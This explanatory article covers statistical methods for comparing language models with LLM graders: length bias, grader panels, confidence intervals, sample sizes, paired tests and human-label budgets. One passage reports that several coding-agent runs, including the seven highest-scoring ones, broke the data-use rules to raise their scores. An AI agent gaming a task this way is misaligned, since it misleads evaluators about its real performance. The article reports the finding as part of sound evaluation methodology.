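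Asking the grader to judge accuracy, completeness and clarity separately reduces the influence of any single impression on its verdict. When Zarei and colleagues used separate criteria and also allowed ties, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% in every setting they tried. This makes the grader more consistent, but not necessarily more often correct.

Soumik compared graders' verdicts with people's on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Combining swapped answer order, a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for three other graders. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that rubrics do not effectively control a grader's preference for its own answers.

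### Adjusting for length

The leaderboard AlpacaEval ranked models by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to a baseline's, and developers could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this with a regression that predicts GPT-4's preference partly from the difference in length. The adjusted win rate is what the regression predicts when that difference is zero. The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

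The support team can do a crude version by hand. Suppose that, of the 400 prompts, the candidate won 174 of the 300 where its reply was longer (58%) and 50 of the 100 where its reply was shorter (50%). Weighting the two groups equally gives a win rate of 54% instead of 56%.

This works only if each model sometimes writes the longer answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition and may give bad estimates when it isn't met. If the candidate's answer had been longer on all 400 prompts, the team would have had no cases where it was shorter to compare, and a regression would have extrapolated to estimate them.

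The adjustment can also leave some of the bias in place. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) prompted one model to write at various lengths and found that its length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%. Giving both models the same word limit, as in the summarisation study, makes the adjustment unnecessary, but the test is fair only if the product will have the same limit.

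### Panels and their shared errors

A team could instead use several graders from different families, whose tastes sometimes cancel. In Li's customer-service data, the four graders leaned in different directions, and accepting a conversation only when at least three of them accepted it reduced the error in the retail comparison to half a point. But on the coding data, where the graders all leaned towards the stronger agents, a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 of a typical single grader.

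Graders share errors as well as tastes. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on these questions and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other sets. But different graders came out best on different sets, and a team without human labels wouldn't know which to pick, so a panel can still be a sensible hedge.

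More capable graders may be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Treating every vote as a separate observation can therefore create false confidence. In one set of simulated tests with ten graders, doing so made a difference look significant in 28% of cases where a test that counted each prompt once did not. If the support team uses three graders on its 400 prompts, it still has 400 observations.

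Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for a grader that might make different errors from ordinary language models. They tested Jev, a grader from TypeSafe that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales, three ordinary language models had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, no panel in the study was significantly more accurate than its best member.

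The choice of panel members matters too. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel balanced between families altered 18.5% of outcomes. A panel with two graders from the candidate's family and none from the incumbent's would bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

### When style is part of the quality

All these corrections assume that the team knows which preferences are mistakes. But customers may well prefer numbered steps for resetting a password, and a reply may be longer because it includes the return address. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that graders mostly reward the information in long answers. When they pasted GPT-4's answers three times over, adding length but no information, the win rate fell below that of the originals. Soumik's graders, including those that penalized padding,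 also chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

A grader's preference for length or formatting is a bias only to the extent that it differs from what users want. The support team can check this against its agents' verdicts on 200 of the 400 prompts. Suppose those verdicts divide as follows.

| | People prefer candidate | Grader prefers candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's reply longer (150) | 83 (55%) | 87 (58%) |
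| Candidate's reply shorter (50) | 21 (42%) | 25 (50%) |
| All (200) | 104 (52%) | 112 (56%) |

Here the agents reward length more than the grader does. The grader overrates the candidate whichever reply is longer, so something else must be responsible, perhaps formatting. With only 50 shorter replies, this pattern is only a hint. Adjusting for length would bring the grader's figure closer to the human one even though length doesn't explain the gap, and it would also lower the agents' figure from 52% to 49%. Correcting the win rate with human labels from the same comparison avoids this problem, because the team doesn't have to decide which features of style are legitimate.

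The labels still reflect the agents' tastes, which may differ from customers'. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol chose the worse retail agent as measured by the database, but a company that cared about the rule against mixing tools and messages might have agreed with its choice. The team has to decide what counts as a good reply before it can call a grader biased.

The support company can also find out how much of the candidate's lead comes from style by telling the incumbent to write in the candidate's style and running the comparison again. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70% by asking for detailed, relevant and logical replies. If new instructions eliminate the candidate's lead and customers like the new style, the company can get most of the benefit without replacing its model.

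## How many comparisons make a win believable

A grader with no bias towards either model can still pick the wrong winner by chance, especially on a small test. Suppose the support team had graded only 30 prompts and the candidate had won 20 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven in about one test in ten, so this 67% win rate isn't decisive. Its exact 95% interval, calculated from the probability of each possible number of wins, runs from about 47% to 83%.

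### Intervals for small test sets

The usual interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the results of repeated tests as a bell curve. This works well with many hundreds of prompts but badly with a few dozen, because the real distribution is lopsided and the standard error is estimated from little data. The failure is most obvious when one model wins every comparison. If the candidate wins 10 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten prompts are too few to show that it would always win.

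Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true pass rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. Two simple alternatives did well: a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, and the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of comparisons and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

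[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 20 wins in 30, it gives 49% to 81%, and for 10 wins in 10, it gives 72% to 100%. The exact interval is also safe, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

For the support team's 224 wins in 400 comparisons, the Wilson interval and the usual one differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The choice matters again when the team splits its results by topic, because only 30 of the comparisons involve disputed refunds. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so the team may as well use it every time.

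### How many comparisons to plan for

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the formula that Miller gives becomes

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

The variance here is the variance of the result on a single prompt. In a head-to-head comparison without ties, it is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the win rate, or about 0.25 when *p* is near 50%. The gain is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many prompts.

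| Share of prompts on which people prefer the candidate | Prompts needed with a perfect grader | Grader right on 85% | Grader right on 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 390 | 780 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,000 | 19,600 |

The last two columns assume that the grader is wrong equally often in each model's favour. A grader that is right on 75% of prompts then turns a true win rate of 52% into a measured 51%. The support team's grader was right about that often, and people seem to prefer the team's candidate by about two points. To confirm this preference from grader verdicts alone, the team would need every conversation the company has in about 40 days.

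A team can also plan for higher power, meaning a greater chance of detecting a real difference. Raising power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to each figure in the table. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used 90% power and planned for about 114 comparisons to distinguish 65% from 50%.

With 400 prompts and a perfect grader, the support team has an 80% chance of detecting a lead only if the lead is at least about seven points. If the true win rate were 52%, a two-point lead, the team would have about a 12% chance of a significant win. The observed win rate would have to reach 54.9% to be significant, so any significant win would overstate the lead at least twofold. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 53 published gains in win rate and found that 70% were too small to distinguish from noise at the usual size of the benchmark used.

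All these numbers assume an unbiased grader, and more prompts don't reduce bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how many verdicts graders need. They took 23 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena in which one model had won at least 60% of the human votes, and drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. With only 25 verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the model people preferred at least 95% of the time on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more to do so on eight pairs, so a good grader can be less noisy than individual voters. But Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach 95% at any of the three sample sizes on eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna did not on 16. On those pairs, the grader either split its verdicts almost evenly or favoured the other model.

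The table assumes that a team requires 5% significance, but a team that weighs expected gains against the switching cost can act on fewer comparisons. Either team can also start with the smallest lead that would justify switching and use the formula to find how many comparisons are needed to detect it. If a lead of less than three points wouldn't justify the switch, there is little reason to run a test large enough to detect a one-point lead.

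### Only the prompts that separate the models count

Giving both models the same prompts is called pairing. A head-to-head comparison does this automatically, but with pass-or-fail grades the team has to keep the results for each task, not just the two overall pass rates. Suppose the support team also has 200 tasks with a clear right outcome, such as finding an order and applying the correct refund rule.

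| | Incumbent passes | Incumbent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Candidate fails | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The candidate gains 24 tasks and loses 14, so

gain = (24 − 14) / 200 = 5 points

standard error = √( 24 + 14 − (24 − 14)²/200 ) / 200 = 3.1 points

The 95% interval is 5 points plus or minus about 6, so the candidate could be slightly worse or much better. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated 75% and 70% as results from separate tests, the margin would have been nearly 9 points, and the team would have needed about twice as many tasks to reduce it to 6.

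The 162 tasks on which the models did equally well don't help show which is better, as the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947. The exact form of McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 38. If the models are equally good, each of those tasks is a coin toss, and 24 or more heads in 38 tosses occur about 7% of the time.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply this test to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In a typical case, the original model passes half the questions, and the compressed model's result differs on a tenth of all questions. Ignoring the pairing then makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is, so a real drop in accuracy can be mistaken for noise. With the exact test, they could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to the compression.

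They also recommend removing questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ. One method for predicting which questions to remove cut the benchmark MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions that mattered. The support team could drop requests for the company's opening hours, but the pass rates on the remaining tasks would no longer describe ordinary traffic. The team also has to choose what to drop without looking at which model won.

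In the sample-size formula, the variance for paired pass-or-fail results is roughly the share of tasks on which the models differ. If they differ on 19% of tasks, as in the table, detecting a true gain of five points takes about 590 tasks. If the candidate were a minor update and they differed on only 10%, it would take about 310. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* checked a similar paired formula on leaderboard data, using three pairs of models whose scores were 6 to 10 points apart. At the recommended sample sizes, the tests detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time, against a target of 80%.

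Ties play the same part in a head-to-head comparison. In the earlier example of 180 wins, 140 losses and 80 ties, the lead is about 2.25 standard errors whether the team counts ties as half wins or drops them, so the evidence that the candidate is better is equally strong. (The team has to calculate the standard error from the actual scores of 1, ½ and 0, since the formula for a simple share makes it too large.)

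The way ties are counted changes how large the improvement looks. With 30 wins, 10 losses and 360 ties, the win rate is 75% if ties are excluded and 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The candidate is almost certainly better, but customers would notice a difference in at most one conversation in ten, so 52.5% is the more useful figure for a release decision. Ties can be common. The five graders that Han and Kim tested in both answer orders tied on 12% to 22% of comparisons.

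### Prompts from the same conversation

Prompts from one conversation aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the customer may lose on all of them. Miller adjusts the standard error for this:

clustered standard error = √( *SE*² + sum of (*s*ᵢ − average)(*s*ⱼ − average) / *n*² )

*SE* is the ordinary standard error, *s* is the score on a prompt, and the sum covers every pair of different prompts from the same group, counted in both orders. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than *SE*. When two models are compared, *s* is the difference between their scores on a prompt.

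The adjustment's effect on the standard error depends on the test. Miller found that it nearly doubled the standard error on a set of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, but added only 10% on one reading test.

If every group has *m* prompts and the correlation within a group is ρ, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Suppose the support team's 400 prompts came from 100 conversations with four prompts each, and the correlation was 0.3. The standard error would rise from 2.5 to 3.4 points, making the estimate about as precise as one from 210 independent prompts. The interval around the grader's 56% would then run from 49% to 63%, so the raw verdict would no longer be significant.

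Bowyer and colleagues found that on small test sets, even the clustered formula gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. A team with plenty of old conversations can avoid the problem by taking one prompt from each.

### Running the same test again

A model may answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt the same 500 software issues ten times, changing nothing between runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran each version once could easily see a three-point difference between two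 copies of the same agent and mistake it for an improvement.

Lowering the temperature to zero didn't help. In theory it makes a model always choose the most likely next word, but rounding errors in the hardware can still change a close choice. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then differed by a phrase, and only one fixed the issue. A temperature of zero also cut one model's success rate from 31% to 20%, so a team that tests at zero may misjudge how well a product works at the temperature its users get.

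At the typical spread between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point gain, and 36 to detect one point. Those figures apply to performance on the same 500 issues. A team that cares about future issues also has to allow for chance in which issues it picked, and rerunning the same ones can't reveal that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

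variance of the gain = (variance between prompts + variance between answers / runs per prompt) / number of prompts

Here, the variance between prompts is how much the true difference between the models changes from one prompt to the next, and the variance between answers is the chance variation in both models' replies to the same prompt.

Wang found that on most benchmarks, when models answer the same questions, results vary more between repeated answers to a question than between questions. Averaging several answers per question can therefore help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, running each model once without pairing the results can detect a difference of about 11 points. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller calculates that in a hypothetical test of 198 questions,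 going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the variation between questions would remain.

Under the formula, a new prompt is always a better use of a model call than another answer to an old prompt. Reruns are useful when prompts are scarce, as with the support team, which has only 200 tasks with a known right outcome.

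Long tasks seem to need the most repetition. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Runs of a single combination typically varied more than the six combinations' averages did. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study covered only one task. A support assistant that answers in one message probably varies less, but one that looks up orders and issues refunds over many steps may behave more like these agents.

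Rerunning the grader on the same answers is usually less informative than grading new ones. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same final verdict all three times on every repeated comparison, and GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. A team should also check that each rerun produces a new reply. Anand found that the service between the researchers and the models had stored earlier replies and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made every grader look perfectly consistent. Readers can rarely check for these problems in published results, since fewer than one in four of the 628 papers Anand audited stated whether the evaluation ran more than once.

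### The best of ten candidates

So far the support team has had one candidate, but a team may try several models, each with several versions of its instructions, and keep whichever scores highest. The top scorer is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky, so its score is too high on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose ten candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and the team measures each one's win rate with a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of ten normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent winner will look about 4 points better than the incumbent, with a win rate of 54%. With two candidates the expected excess is 1.4 points, and with a hundred it is 6.3. The chance that at least one of the ten will appear significantly better than the incumbent is 22%. These figures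 assume that the errors in the measured win rates are independent. If all ten candidates answer the same prompts, their errors are partly shared and the excess is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.7 points.

If the support team's 56% was the best of ten such results, luck could account for most of the lead. If the team divided its 5% significance level by ten to allow for this, the winner would need a lead of about 7 points, so 56% would fall short. Testing the winner once more on new prompts is usually better, because those prompts played no part in choosing it.

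The candidate with the highest score may also have cheated. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on how the program could use the data. A team should therefore check for such violations before it ranks its candidates.

### When the luck belongs to the incumbent

The incumbent was usually chosen over other candidates. If the team chose it because it had the highest score on a set of prompts, its score on those prompts is probably inflated, and the standard advice is to test the next candidate on new ones. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, November 2026) shows that this isn't always necessary. The incumbent's inflated score makes the new candidate look worse by comparison, so the team is less likely to switch to a model that isn't better.

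The old prompts are worth keeping because the incumbent has already answered them, so only the candidate has to generate new answers. Each new prompt needs two answers, one from each model. With 256 new answers, the team can compare the models on 256 old prompts or 128 new ones.

Chen and Li prove that the exact McNemar test, carried out on the old prompts or on a mixture of old and new, still approves a candidate that is no better at most 5% of the time. The argument concerns the prompts on which the two models differ:

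1. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each of these prompts with a probability of at most one half.
2. Every such prompt that the candidate wins is one that the incumbent failed.
3. Each failure made the incumbent less likely to finish first in the original contest.
4. Since the incumbent did finish first, a long run of wins for the candidate on these prompts is less likely than it would be on new ones.

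The proof uses the exact test because the normal approximation can fail when the models rarely differ. If they differ on only three prompts and the candidate wins all three, the result is significant under the normal approximation, although equally good models would produce it one time in eight.

In experiments with two small language models, Chen and Li chose each incumbent from three versions on 256 prompts, then trained it further to produce a candidate. The incumbents' scores on those prompts were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average. Some of this inflation carried over to the candidates, so the old prompts understated their gains by only 1.1 to 1.8 points. This bias guards against false wins, but it could easily cause a team to miss a two-point improvement.

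The extra comparisons roughly made up for this. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, reusing the old prompts approved 22 of 24 useful updates and none of 24 that the researchers had trained in ways likely to do damage. A test of the same cost on new prompts approved 21 of the useful updates and none of the others. On a grammar task, reuse approved 26 of 32 useful updates and new prompts approved 28. Neither experiment showed that one method led to more accurate models than the other. Reuse did better on an earlier set of 112 useful updates, approving 99 while new prompts approved 86, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact.

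The guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent, the scores are pass or fail, and the team chose the incumbent by its pass rate on the same prompts with the same scoring. It also requires that nobody used those results to shape or choose the candidate. Chen and Li give an example with 19 prompts and two candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent. A team that picks one in advance has a 2.8% chance of a false upgrade, but picking whichever scores higher on the old prompts raises the chance to 5.3%, above the 5% limit. More candidates would probably raise it further. The guarantee also covers only one upgrade, so it doesn't limit the errors that build up when a team reuses the same prompts across releases.

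The support team could meet these conditions with its 200 tasks if it had picked the incumbent by its pass rate on them and kept the result for each task. A new model would qualify as a candidate if its provider had never seen the tasks and the team chose it for reasons other than its score on them, such as price. If the team then rewrote the model's instructions several times while checking its score on those tasks, it would need new tasks for the final test.

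## How much human review a change of model needs

Grader verdicts cost almost nothing, but the human labels needed to correct them take up an agent's time. The team therefore has to decide how many labels to collect, and the grader can reduce that number only by a limited amount.

### Why correlation sets the saving

When the support agents label only a sample of comparisons, the grader's verdicts on the rest are useful only if they predict what the agents would have said. The squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts, written ρ² or R², is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the grader's verdicts account for. Weighted prediction-powered inference can remove that share of the uncertainty, and only more labels can reduce the rest. With unlimited graded comparisons,

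labels needed with the grader = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Extra grader verdicts stop helping because they only make the grader's average more precise. Measuring the gap between that average and people's average still requires human-labelled comparisons. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts no unbiased method can do better, unless it models how the verdicts depend on the individual prompt. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have.

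A grader with a high agreement rate may not reduce the number of human labels needed. In the earlier example, a grader that passes 90% of answers at random agrees with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

A team still needs to correct the grader's scores when the grader agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests on raw grader scores and found that, for ratings on a scale, false positives were most common when agreement with people was "almost perfect", at around 0.80 to 0.90 on the usual measures. This is presumably because a precise grader makes even a small bias look significant. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which using the grader made each human label worth about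 1.6 labels on average, and ignoring the grader if ρ² is below 0.2. The support team's grader has a ρ² of about 0.25, so it is usable but won't save many human labels.

### Graders no better than the model they grade

A new model may well be better than the grader at the task. Dorner and colleagues prove that the grader can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, because ρ² is at most one half. The theorem assumes that every score is pass or fail, that the labelled cases are a random sample, and that the grader agrees with the human label at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds.

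Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader judges 90 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the grader rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are rejections of right answers. Half of its rejections are then mistaken. The squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is 0.44 in this case, so using the grader reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

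The general proof fixes the model's score and the agreement rate, so only the split of the grader's mistakes between accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones can vary. Calculus shows that ρ² is highest at one of the two extremes of this split. If the grader accepts every bad answer, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it rejects every bad answer, as in the example, ρ² approaches 1/2 as the model and the grader both approach perfect accuracy.

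The saving can be far smaller. In the earlier refund-ticket example, where the grader ranked the two models in the wrong order, its verdicts have a ρ² of about 0.01, so using it would save about one human label in a hundred.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks with models from 2023 and 2024. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, three graders assessed models of varying strength. The best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently increased the saving. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, it slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model five points less accurate than the grader, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

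The limit is less strict when the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, it could in principle cut the number of labels needed to a quarter, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a twentieth. A grader can be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a grader with access to the payment records can easily tell whether a refund went through, even if it would be a poor support agent. A grader can also be more accurate when it is a strong model assessing a small, cheap one, or when a company has enough old labels to train a specialised grader.

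The theorem doesn't apply to the support team's head-to-head comparison either. The candidate's "score" there is its win rate of 52%, well below the 75% of comparisons on which the grader agrees with people. But when two models are closely matched and the grader isn't biased towards either, the grader must agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons to halve the number of human labels needed. The team's agents agree with one another on 81%. A grader that agreed with an agent at that rate would reduce the labels needed by at most 38%.

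### Planning the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the correlation into a plan. The grader scores every case, and people label a random subset. Because the team itself sets each case's chance of being labelled, the estimate stays valid even if the grader predicts people badly. Write *n*\* for the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a grader, and *N* for the number of graded cases. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

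labels needed = *N* × (1 − R²) / (*N*/*n*\* − R²)

Kim's example is a study that has a grader with an R² of 0.70 and needs to be as precise as it would be with 200 human labels. With 2,000 graded cases, 65 human labels are enough. With only 400 graded cases, the formula gives a minimum of 93, so a team that can collect 100 labels has enough. The table compares this grader with the support team's.

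| Graded cases | Labels to match 200, R² of 0.70 | Labels to match 200, R² of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93 | 172 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 154 |
| Unlimited | 60 | 150 |

The bottom row shows the minimum number of human labels needed, *n*\* × (1 − R²), however many conversations the automated grader scores. Even if it graded every conversation the support team has ever had, the team would still need 150 human labels to match the precision of 200 without the grader. A better grader would lower this minimum.

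The minimum number of human labels rises with the precision required. Confirming a two-point gain at the usual 80% power would take about 4,900 human labels without the grader. With this grader, the minimum is about 3,700, however many conversations it grades. If it graded a whole month's 15,000 conversations, the team would still need about 4,000 human labels.

The team's R² is estimated from 200 labels, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.36, which puts the floor between about 130 and 170 labels. Kim warns that overestimating R² leads to too few labels, and recommends planning with a deliberately low figure.

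### Labelling where the grader predicts people poorly

A grader may predict human labels well on some topics and badly on others, and collecting human labels is most useful where it predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the grader has an R² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 on the other half. The plan that matches the precision of 200 human labels with the fewest labels uses 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Labeling 150 from the first half and 45 from the second is equally precise but requires 195 labels.

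If cases cost the same to label and verdicts vary equally in every group, the best labelling rate for each group is proportional to √(1 − R²). This usually saves only a modest number of labels compared with an even spread. In Kim's example, an even spread would take about 101 labels instead of 94. With R² values of 0.8 and 0.1, the saving is at most 13%, and with 0.6 and 0.3 it barely exceeds 2%.

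The support team might therefore label a larger share of refund disputes than of questions about account settings. It must still sample at random within each topic, and weight each topic by its true share of traffic when computing the overall win rate, so that refund disputes don't count for too much. It should also base the split on measured correlations rather than on where the grader looks doubtful. In one of Li's simulations, an audit that focused on tasks where the grader's verdicts on the two versions differed gave a slightly wider interval than a random audit of the same size.

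### Auditing a new version against the old one

An audit has people, or a reliable test, determine the outcomes on a random sample of current tasks. Li gives a formula for its size when each version either succeeds or fails on a task:

tasks to audit = 1 / [ 1/*N* + Δ² / ( (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) ) ]

Here *N* is the number of tasks in the pool, Δ is the difference the team wants to detect, and *D* is the share of tasks on which only one version succeeds. ρ is the correlation between the true difference on each task and the difference in the grader's verdicts. The formula includes 1/*N* because auditing the entire pool would settle which version does better on it. This term drops out if the team wants to know about future tasks.

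Li's example has two versions that differ on 25% of tasks, a true gain of five points, and a ρ of 0.46.

| Where the team wants to measure the gain | Tasks to audit without a grader | With a grader |
|---|---|---|
| A pool of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| A pool of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Future tasks | 778 | 613 |

Each audited task needs an outcome for both versions, so the human work may be double these figures. The last row applies to a release, because customers will send new requests. The number of tasks in that row exceeds the size of both pools, so a test of a few hundred tasks can't reliably detect a five-point gain between versions this similar.

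The correlation of 0.46 came from web-browsing agents and was the highest in Li's data. The typical correlation was 0.21 for coding agents and 0.14 for the retail support agents, so a grader would save about 4% and 2% of the labels, respectively.

Graders help least between similar versions because such versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they differ show which is better, but the grader makes mistakes on all of them. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions and their outcomes are equally variable, Li shows that

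gain for the difference = gain for a single score × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*ₑ)

The gain is how much the grader increases the information each label provides, so a gain of 0.5 means that 100 labels are as informative as 150 would be without the grader. The correlation between the two versions' outcomes is *r*, and the correlation between the grader's errors on them is *r*ₑ. If *r* is 0.6 and *r*ₑ is 0.2, a gain of 0.5 for one version's score becomes 0.25 for the difference between the two scores. Shared errors increase the gain because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

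The deciding tasks may also be the hardest to grade. In the web-browsing data, graders wrongly accepted 22% of failures on tasks where the other agent succeeded, compared with 13% on tasks where both failed. (The support team's ρ of 0.5 comes from direct comparisons of two answers, so it needs no further reduction. Its 200 pass-or-fail tasks would.)

Li recommends the following procedure for a release:

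1. Use the grader's verdicts to decide which new versions deserve an audit.
2. Draw tasks at random and obtain the outcome for both versions on each.
3. Estimate the difference with weighted prediction-powered inference, using the grader's verdicts on the whole pool.
4. Treat 40 audited tasks as a rough minimum, because intervals from smaller audits are too narrow.
5. Publish the grader's error rates for each version alongside the scores.

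In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 points to 14.2. The audit was valid with or without them, so the grader helps mainly in the first step.

Each release needs new human labels because a grader's error rates depend on which model's answers it grades. Many teams keep a fixed set of labelled answers and regrade it regularly, which is worth doing because providers sometimes change a model without notice. But those answers came from earlier models, so regrading them can't show whether the grader is unusually lenient towards the candidate's mistakes. Teams can still reuse pass-or-fail labels on the incumbent's old answers and label only the candidate's answers to the same prompts. Head-to-head labels can't be reused, because each new candidate creates a new pair of answers to compare.

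Arawjo adds that a team must not improve its grader on the same labels it later uses for the correction. Even rewording the instructions after looking at a few disagreements fits the grader to those cases, so the correction underestimates the grader's errors on other cases.

### Buying labels while they are worth their cost

The 3,700-label figure assumes that the team wants statistical significance. A team that weighs costs can instead estimate how much additional labels would improve its decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of sample information as the expected benefit of the decision made after a study, minus the expected benefit of the best decision available now. Additional labels have value in this sense only if they might change the decision, and the team should buy them as long as the next one adds more value than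 it costs.

With normal estimates, the calculation takes four steps.

1. Write *g* for the expected gain from switching minus the switching cost, and *v* for the variance of what the team now believes about the gain.
2. Find the sampling variance *e* of the new evidence. For *k* new head-to-head labels, with plenty of graded comparisons, it is 2,500 × (1 − ρ²) / *k* in squared percentage points.
3. Find *w*, the typical distance by which the new evidence will move the expected gain, from *w*² = *v*² / (*v* + *e*).
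4. Calculate the value of the labels:

value = *w* × φ(*g*/*w*) − |*g*| × Φ(−|*g*|/*w*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The last step uses the unit normal loss integral, a formula for the average of a normal quantity when its negative values count as zero. The formula suits this problem because a team that expects a loss from switching can keep the incumbent and lose nothing. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) extends it to choices among three options.

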